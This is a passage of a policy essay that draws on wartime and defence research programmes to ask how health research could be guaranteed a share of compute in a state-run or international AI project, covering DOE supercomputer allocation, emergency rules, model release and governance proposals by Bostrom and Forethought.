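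The US regulator authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, seven months after the announcement. Its makers, Pfizer and BioNTech, had a large advance order from the government but paid for most of the development themselves. Vaccination began slowly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. Hospitals still needed staff to give the injections after the army had delivered the vaccine.

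Defence research had also helped medicine before the pandemic. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to work on mRNA medicines against infectious diseases. The Pentagon wanted to protect troops from unfamiliar infections, and Moderna later used the same technology in one of the main COVID vaccines.

Targeted medical programmes like this are unusual in the United States, where medical researchers usually choose their own topics. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* gives Warp Speed and the 1970s War on Cancer as exceptions. Gross and Sampat consider Warp Speed a success but think it was too narrow, because doctors also needed better tests, treatments and ways of looking after patients. An office like OSRD could have managed all of these together.

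### Biopreparat: weapons work behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products, but its institutes secretly turned anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons for the Soviet military. Western governments learned the details only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it had more than 30,000 employees at its peak.

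Biopreparat did produce some real medicines, which also made its cover story more believable. An outsider who counted all its vaccine institutes as health spending would have badly misjudged how the Soviet Union divided its effort between security and health. Medicine lost research as well as money, because scientists who could have been developing treatments for dangerous infections were instead breeding antibiotic-resistant strains, and they couldn't publish what they learned.

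Some of this expertise eventually reached patients. Vector, a Siberian institute that had worked on smallpox weapons, moved into public health after the Soviet Union collapsed. It developed one of Russia's COVID vaccines almost 50 years after Biopreparat was founded.

### Does defence research displace private research?

These cases can't show whether public defence research usually helps the rest of the economy. It might train scientists and pay for laboratories that companies then use for civilian products, or it might hire the scientists those companies needed. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and separate data on 12,586 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

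Their basic equation relates the research that companies in an industry pay for themselves, *R*, to the research that the government paid companies in that industry to do a year earlier, *S*:

**ln R = α · ln S + other factors**

The number α is an elasticity. If it is 0.5, a 10% rise in government money leads companies to spend about 5% more of their own. If it is negative, companies spend less of their own when government money rises.

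A simple comparison could easily mislead, because governments may direct money to industries that are already growing or to ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked for changes in funding unrelated to an industry's prospects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, US defence research spending rose by a third in three years. Aerospace always gets a lot of this money and textiles almost none. If private research then grows faster in aerospace than in textiles, and by a wider margin in the US than in other countries, the defence money is a likely cause.

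To apply this to many countries, they predicted each industry's defence funding by multiplying a country's total defence research budget by the industry's typical share. They took the shares from US and French data so that a government's decision to rescue one of its own industries wouldn't distort the result. They also checked whether companies were spending more on research just because they expected more military orders. Military spending on wages and non-research purchases did not predict private research spending, which suggests that demand wasn't the main explanation.

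Moretti and colleagues found that public money raised private research. In their preferred estimate for the international data, 10% more government funding led to about 5.2% more private research the following year. The version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025 had much the same result.

In dollars, the effect varies widely. For the average industry in the data, an elasticity of 0.52 means that an extra public dollar leads to about $6 of private research spending. The figure is high because companies in these industries typically spend almost 12 times as much on research as governments give them, so even a small percentage increase in private spending amounts to a large sum. In US aerospace, where the public share is much larger, $3 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private research, or about 64 cents per dollar. Among French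 firms, an extra public euro led to about 85 cents of private spending.

All these figures are uncertain. Without the United States, the international estimate is 0.56, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 1.05. The estimate for French firms is 0.12, with an interval that just includes zero. It seems fairly safe to conclude that defence research doesn't usually displace private research in the same industry, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

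The effect on productivity is also modest. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the increase in US defence research after 2001 raised productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points a year. Some of the benefit goes abroad, because more public research in one country tends to raise private research in the same industry elsewhere. A government worried about a rival might therefore keep more results secret, which would also keep them from its own hospitals.

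### Why spillovers are a poor substitute for health funding

Moretti and colleagues do not compare defence research with other kinds of public research. Their measure of government funding also leaves out work done in universities and government laboratories, where much medical research takes place. So the study can't show that a dollar spent on defence research helps patients as much as a dollar spent on medical research.

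A rough calculation with the aerospace figure suggests that funding defence research usually helps medicine less than funding medical research directly. Suppose a government gives defence companies $100 million, and they add $64 million of their own. If a tenth of this work is useful to medicine, health gains the equivalent of $16.4 million in research. Giving the $100 million to medical researchers would provide about six times as much, even if nobody else contributed. For defence to do equally well, 61% of the research it pays for or attracts would have to be useful to medicine.

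The same problem affects broader claims about wartime science. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) summarises another paper by Gross and Sampat, on patents, and reports that the wave of innovation lasted through the 1970s. But innovation here includes patents on better radios as well as patents on drugs.

Nobody would have built the Oak Ridge reactor just to treat thyroid disease, but using it for that purpose after the war cost relatively little. Similarly, a government that has already built a huge computing cluster for security could lend it out for medical work at little extra cost when it is not busy. This low extra cost is a reason to share the cluster, but only a weak reason to build it for security in the first place.

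### When health gained

| Programme | Link to security | Who ran it | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD's medical committee | Soldiers needed treatment | Civilian scientists, with military advisers | Many published, and drugs reached civilians |
| Radioisotopes | Spare capacity in a plutonium reactor | A civilian commission that also made nuclear weapons | Isotopes supplied widely, some experiments hidden |
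| Human Genome Project | Radiation damage to genes | The Energy Department and NIH | Published within about a day from 1996 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Military logistics | HHS and the Department of Defense | Vaccines offered to everyone |
| Biopreparat | Secret weapons work | A civilian agency in name only | Mostly secret |

Military need brought money to medicine quickly, but it favoured the illnesses and injuries of young adults in the field, such as infections, burns and malaria. Research on dementia or ageing would not have qualified. An immediate threat to civilians can also bring money quickly, as COVID did, but the funding tends to end when the threat does. OSRD's medical committee closed soon after the war, but its work continued because the Public Health Service took over about 40 unfinished contracts. These became the start of NIH's grants to outside researchers.

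Civilian control helped medicine only if the agency was independent in practice. OSRD's scientists worked closely with the military but could promise Florey help with penicillin on their own judgement. Biopreparat was civilian in name but worked for the military. Whether results reached people outside the agency is a better sign of who benefited than civilian control, since doctors could use a published genome or a shipment of iodine even if the agency behind it also designed bombs.

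Five programmes are too few to estimate the odds that a future one would help patients. They are also among the best known, and people tend to remember crash programmes that produced something.

### Where AI is different

The biggest difference is that weapons and medicine would compete for the same machines in an AI project. OSRD did have to ration top scientists and materials, and it gave penicillin high priority alongside radar and fission. But its malaria doctors and penicillin tanks were of no use for designing rockets or detecting submarines, whereas chips can be used for both medicine and weapons. The study by Moretti and colleagues is least reassuring on this point. Public research raises private research when companies can hire more people and buy more equipment, and the supply of researchers in their data does seem to have been fairly flexible. But if the supply of chips is fixed,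 any computing time used for security is unavailable for medicine.

Penicillin also reached civilians because the army needed only enough to treat its infected soldiers, and production eventually exceeded that. States competing in cyber operations may have no such limit on the AI capability they can use.

Medicine also had far fewer resources then. OSRD's medical committee spent about $21 million, roughly ten times what the federal government had previously spent on medical research. NIH now has a budget of $47 billion and a large drug industry to work with, so the same share of a state-run project might make less difference. It could make more if a new model can do research that no amount of money could buy before, but we can't settle that from what happened in the 1940s.

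Once Germany and Japan had surrendered, the US government could release most of its wartime medical results and let its scientists go home, but a rivalry over AI might go on for decades without a surrender. Oak Ridge could also ship isotopes to hospitals without revealing how to build a bomb, and doctors used them for experiments that nobody in the bomb project had thought of. A frontier model would be even more useful for such experiments, but doctors would need the same model that security agencies would want to keep to themselves.

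## What could guarantee health a share?

A government can promise health a fifth of a powerful model's computing time years before the model exists, when the promise requires no sacrifice. When the promise comes due, security agencies will know what else they could do with that fifth. If a rival then attacks the electricity grid, even officials who made the promise sincerely may think it irresponsible to keep it. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases like this, where the plan that was best to announce is no longer the plan the government wants to follow.

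No arrangement fully guarantees health a share, because a state that runs the project can usually change its rules. But some promises are slower and more embarrassing to break than others. How hard a promise is to break depends mostly on who controls the compute, what the rules permit in an emergency, and whether an outsider can check what health received.

Putting a civilian agency in charge is the simplest arrangement, but it is a weak guarantee on its own. A president can still give the agency emergency orders, outsiders see only what it publishes, and agencies tend to put their own missions first. A health ministry would be a more natural protector of medical research, but security agencies would be reluctant to leave the best model with a ministry that has little experience guarding secrets. A civilian agency is more useful if it has to follow published rules for sharing its computers,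 as the US Energy Department does for some of its largest machines.

### How the Energy Department shares its supercomputers

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, are two of the fastest supercomputers in the world. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, give the current division of their time among three programmes:

| Programme | Share of time | Who chooses the projects | Purpose |
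|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers of the two computing centres, after outside peer review | Large scientific projects, whoever funds them |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 30% | Energy Department officials, after outside peer review | The department's mission, national emergencies and new users |
| Director's discretion | 10% | The heads of the two centres | Trial runs and the centres' own priorities |

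INCITE comes closest to a protected share for outside scientists. Expert panels rank proposals by scientific merit and likely impact, and computing specialists check that each team can use the machine efficiently. A committee of managers then makes the awards, often granting less time than requested so that more projects can run. The program accepts applicants of any nationality and gives no preference to those with Energy Department funding, so a cancer biologist with an NIH grant competes on equal terms with a nuclear physicist (INCITE, 2024).

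For 2026, 75 of 142 proposals received supercomputer time. Applicants requested about 2.2 times the available hours on Frontier and 1.8 times those on Aurora. Reviewers judged 88% of the proposals worth supporting, so many of those received no time.

Outsiders can check these awards fairly easily. INCITE (2026) publishes each project's title, leader, scientific field and allocation in node-hours (a node is one of the computers that make up the machine, and on Frontier it has four AI chips). OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing centre, lists among its highlights 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for a study of a protein on the surface of HIV and 1.3 million on Aurora for drugs that target RNA. These are 3.3% of INCITE's time on Frontier and 4.4% of its time on Aurora. Anyone who classified all 75 projects could work out a total for health.

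INCITE also keeps out a lot of security work, since its rules ban classified information and information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the rules ban data that identify individuals too. Health researchers can simulate proteins and drugs on these machines but can't load named patients' records, so the rules favour laboratory biology over research based on hospital records.

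ALCC is much less open to medicine. Applicants need a contact in an Energy Department research programme, and the department may reject without review a proposal unrelated to its mission. The department's *ALCC FAQ* lists biological and environmental research and the National Nuclear Security Administration among these programmes, but no health agency. The FAQ also describes the awards as focused on the department's science priorities and "administration priorities", so a new president could redirect them without changing any percentage.

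The department also uses ALCC for emergencies. It had already given the Army Corps of Engineers computing time for storm-surge calculations after Hurricane Katrina, according to the Department of Energy (2009). Emergency computing can also serve health, as it did in 2020, when the department lent its supercomputers to COVID researchers. As long as urgent work fits within ALCC's 30%, INCITE projects lose no computing time. A state-run project could copy this by setting aside an emergency reserve in advance, so that officials don't turn first to health's share when they need more chips.

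### What a percentage can hide

"Up to 60%" sets a maximum. INCITE awarded the full 60% for 2026, but the department could award 40% and still comply with that wording. A guarantee for health would need to set a minimum, using words such as "at least".

The percentage also applies only to "allocatable" hours. Frontier's 9,856 nodes would provide about 86 million node-hours if they all ran all year. INCITE's 60% came to 37 million, which is 43% of that theoretical capacity. The difference between 60% and 43% is probably mostly maintenance, repairs and idle time between jobs, but managers of a secret project could also leave out hours they had already given to security agencies. On Frontier's figures, 20% for health would be about 14% of the machine's theoretical capacity.

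The rule would also have to cover every machine, because a classified cluster outside it would dilute health's share without anyone breaking a promise.

The Department of Energy has changed the shares of computing time it gives its programmes. When it started INCITE in 2004, it reserved 10% of its science office's computing time for the programme and planned to give it at least 80% of the hours on its new leadership machines. In 2009 a single official, the head of the department's computing research, was to set the share for ALCC, another allocation programme, anywhere between 5% and 30%. A health quota based on the same kind of policy would last only as long as officials supported it. Congress could write the quota into law, but it could also repeal that law.

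INCITE already reserves 10% of its allocatable time for one group, researchers within ten years of their PhD who have not led an INCITE project before. Their proposals go through the same reviews as everyone else's, but the management committee considers the good ones separately. In 2026 these researchers received 16%.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the quota works. Early-career researchers received well over the minimum, so they might have received as much without the quota, and INCITE has not had to choose between the quota and an urgent military request. It is also much easier to check when someone earned a PhD than to decide whether a project on engineered viruses is health research, and a security agency would have a reason to say that it is.

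### What an emergency does to a quota

If the government suspends health's share *q* for a fraction *p* of the time, the share averages *q*(1 − *p*). For example, a 20% share suspended one year in three averages 13.3%.

This average understates the damage if the emergency comes early, when a new model is most valuable. Suppose 60% of the value of using a model comes in its first year, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, as competitors catch up. The table compares several emergency rules.

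| Rule | Health's share in years 1, 2 and 3 | Average share of hours | Share of the model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Suspended in year 3 | 20%, 20%, 0% | 13.3% | 18% |
| Suspended in year 1 | 0%, 20%, 20% | 13.3% | 8% |
| Halved in year 1 | 10%, 20%, 20% | 16.7% | 14% |
| Suspended in year 1, hours repaid later | 0%, 30%, 30% | 20% | 12% |

If the government repays health's lost hours, health still loses two-fifths of the value, because the repaid hours come when the model is no longer special. To make up the full value, the government would have to give health 50% in both later years. Without repaying any hours, a rule that lets security take at most half of health's share preserves more value than repayment does.

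The first year is also when a government is most likely to declare an emergency, because neither it nor its rivals know yet what the new model can do. So limiting how much of health's share the government can take in an emergency seems more important than setting a high quota. A suspension of the quota could also end after 60 days unless the legislature renewed it, so the government would have to keep defending its decision.

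Another weakness of a ring-fenced budget is that it buys less compute if prices rise. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. If security agencies bid the price up to $4, it buys 25 million. A compute quota avoids this but doesn't fund the laboratories and trials that turn an idea into a treatment, so health would need both a quota and a budget.

### Releasing models and results on a schedule

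A government could instead promise to publish each model, or a medical version of it, within a fixed time. Health researchers could then run it on their own chips, and anyone could check whether the government met the deadline. An emergency could still delay a release. But this is the only one of the arrangements that the government can't reverse after carrying it out, because it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

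That is also why security agencies would resist it most. Criminals and rival states could copy the same file and might be able to remove its safeguards. The risk is lower if the government publishes only results, such as a drug's structure or a map of how a protein folds. A medical service that outsiders can query without receiving the weights would carry a risk between the two, but the government could switch it off at any time.

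Whether release is the default matters a great deal. If a model is released after 12 months unless a review board finds a specific danger and explains it to the legislature, the security agencies have to make a case for withholding each model. If a model is released when the board approves it, the agencies only have to wait. Under either rule, with the 60-30-10 values above, a model released after a year has already lost most of its advantage.

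### A separate machine for health

Health researchers could also have their own cluster, as Britain's civilian researchers do. An emergency would then be less of a threat to their share, because security agencies would have to seize someone else's machine, which people would notice. Outsiders could count its chips. But the researchers would still need the newest model, so the rules would have to require that they get each new version on the same day as security agencies.

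A separate machine also falls behind unless somebody keeps paying for upgrades. If health has 20,000 chips and security has 80,000, health starts with 20% of the total. If the security cluster then doubles every year while the health cluster stays the same, health's share falls to 11% after one year and 6% after two.

It also matters who owns the machine. Skinner describes DB-FORGE, the Department of War's biosecurity computing system. It is a separate machine for biology, but the department pays for it, so the department would not have to seize it in a military emergency.

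### Bostrom's open global investment model

All these arrangements assume that the government runs the project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. The host government would set safety rules and could stop the companies from selling dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument against moving towards a state-run project.

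He has two main reasons. Property law already exists and people broadly trust it, whereas a new institution would take years to set up. And if powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose both a government takeover and a reckless race.

In this model, hospitals, drug companies and armies each buy as much computing as they can afford, and there is no state cluster to divide. Health's share could be large, since medicine is a huge industry, but nothing guarantees it. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, as Bostrom points out, and it might restrict sales of the best models, even to its own citizens, because the models have dual uses. Listed companies' accounts rarely show how much computing each kind of customer used.

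The most obvious objection is that companies would neglect patients who can't pay. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders, but asks what the realistic alternative is, since a nationalised US project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two forms of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

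He also suggests ways for the benefits to reach people who own no shares. Governments would tax the profits and spend the money on services. Charities and public funds could hold shares on behalf of the poor. Competition would push companies to pass some of the gains on to customers, and a company that feared public resentment might offer some tools free or at cost.

These replies address ownership better than medicine. A Gini coefficient for shares measures who gets the profits, not who gets treated. Patients in Malawi would benefit more from a cheap malaria drug published by a nationalised project than from an expensive one sold by a widely owned company, even if they owned no part of the project. Tax revenue goes mainly to the countries where the companies and shareholders are, and most of those don't have malaria. Free tools would help researchers in countries that do, but someone would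 still have to pay for trials and clinics. Bostrom's model would probably serve well-insured patients better than a security-minded state project. For everyone else, it depends on taxes and charity, which could also be used to buy compute for neglected diseases.

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, expects the government to intervene if a private company is about to build AGI first. The result would be a government project after all, set up in haste and without other countries. Bostrom takes this risk seriously and suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that let a group of governments shut the data centres down. But such a switch would be a poor way to protect a health quota, because few governments would turn off a whole AI project when cancer researchers lost 5% of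 their hours.

### Forethought's international project

Forethought prefers a project that several governments own together. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build the system and ban frontier training outside the project.

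A monopoly, even a short one, would ease the pressure to build weapons first. Forethought argues that the project could then slow down at dangerous moments, ban some uses, and speed up uses with less economic or military value. This is the proposal's main attraction for health, particularly for research that neither companies nor armies want. The draft treaty's definition of beneficial AGI also includes helping people "live longer, happier and more flourishing lives".

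The proposal reserves no money or compute for health. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. A few major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, need two-thirds. The division of compute isn't one of them, so the US government could decide alone how much health gets.

The two-thirds rule could even work against health. The other founders' 15% would bring the United States to 67%, just enough to approve a release. Everyone else would have at most 48%, so the United States could block the release of any medical model, and no coalition could force one without it. To protect health, the treaty would have to reverse the default, so that a minimum share for health applied unless two-thirds voted to suspend it. The United States could not suspend it alone.

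The main objections are that the project could be slow and bureaucratic, and that it would concentrate enormous power in one place. Forethought accepts both as real risks. It would let the United States make everyday decisions to speed up the project, but more US control leaves the other members less able to protect health. It would also spread the data centres and the encrypted parts of the model among the founders so that no country can easily take over. Forethought is only tentatively in favour of the project. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to take further.

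A narrower monopoly might do more for medicine. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting only very large training runs that are meant to automate AI research or chip design, or that could produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other models, including AI for cancer screening, so medical researchers would not depend entirely on a share of the project.

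Even here, Forethought would permit health work rather than promote it. It suggests grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments for AI that helps society cope with AI itself, for example by improving forecasts or negotiations. Governments could use the same incentives for neglected diseases. The boundary between permitted and forbidden work would also be hard to draw for vaccine research, and Forethought worries that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

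### Sharing benefits with other countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) argues that international collaboration could help AI support sustainable development. Forethought's draft treaty is more specific. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they didn't attack members or train frontier models without permission. They could buy access to some models and trade in products that AI had developed. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, with half divided equally among countries and half by population.

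Suppose the project pays out $1 trillion in profit and 190 countries qualify. A country of 100 million people would get about $890 million, or $9 per person, while a country of one million would get about $270 million, or $270 per person. Nine dollars per person would pay for some vaccines but not for a health system. Access to cheap new medicines could easily be worth more than the money.

Patients could also lose that access because of what their government does. A country that lost its good standing would be cut off from all AI-related trade, which seems to include AI-designed medicines. Forethought argues that the benefits have to depend on good behaviour, because otherwise countries would have less reason to refrain from stealing the model or racing to build their own. That makes sense for chips and general models, but the treaty could exempt medicine, as US sanctions usually do, and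 still leave plenty to withhold.

Benefit-sharing has the same weakness as a domestic quota. The countries with the model make the promise before they know what it is worth, and the countries meant to benefit have little power to enforce it. Equity shares are somewhat safer than a general pledge, since everyone can see whether the payment arrived.

### Would a quota cost a state its lead?

A government that puts security first will object that any binding quota for health slows the work that keeps it ahead of rivals. Suppose it could finish a defensive system in 10 months using its whole cluster, and its rival needs 13. If progress is proportional to compute, giving 20% of the cluster to health stretches the 10 months to 12.5, and the three-month lead shrinks to about two weeks. If progress rises only with the square root of compute, because researchers and experiments also matter, the work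 takes about 11.2 months and the lead is still 1.8 months.

The loss could be serious, though the first figure is close to the worst case. It also applies only if the government would have given health nothing without a quota. If it would have given 10% anyway, a 20% quota diverts only the other 10%.

The government could reduce the quota's burden on security by reviewing it regularly. Health might get 20% in normal times and never less than 10%, and every six months the government would decide whether the rival had caught up enough to justify the lower figure. Health's chips would then also be a reserve, part of which security agencies could use within hours. But those agencies hold most of the evidence about the rival, so someone independent with a security clearance, such as an inspector who reports to the legislature, would have to check their claims. The government would also have to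 publish the resulting percentage, even if the reasons stayed secret.

Mutual limits would protect the lead better. If both states in the example give 20% to health, one finishes in 12.5 months and the other in 16.25, so the lead grows from 3 months to 3.75. In the earlier two-state model, both governments also did better with a shared limit on security than without one.

Each side would have to believe that the other was keeping to the limit. A rival can read a list of awards for a civilian supercomputer but can't learn anything from it about a hidden cluster. Forethought's draft treaty provides for oversight of very large training runs, which need so many chips that only a handful of organisations could attempt them. Checking a health quota would also require inspecting how each state uses its finished models, including on the classified machines it least wants a rival to see.
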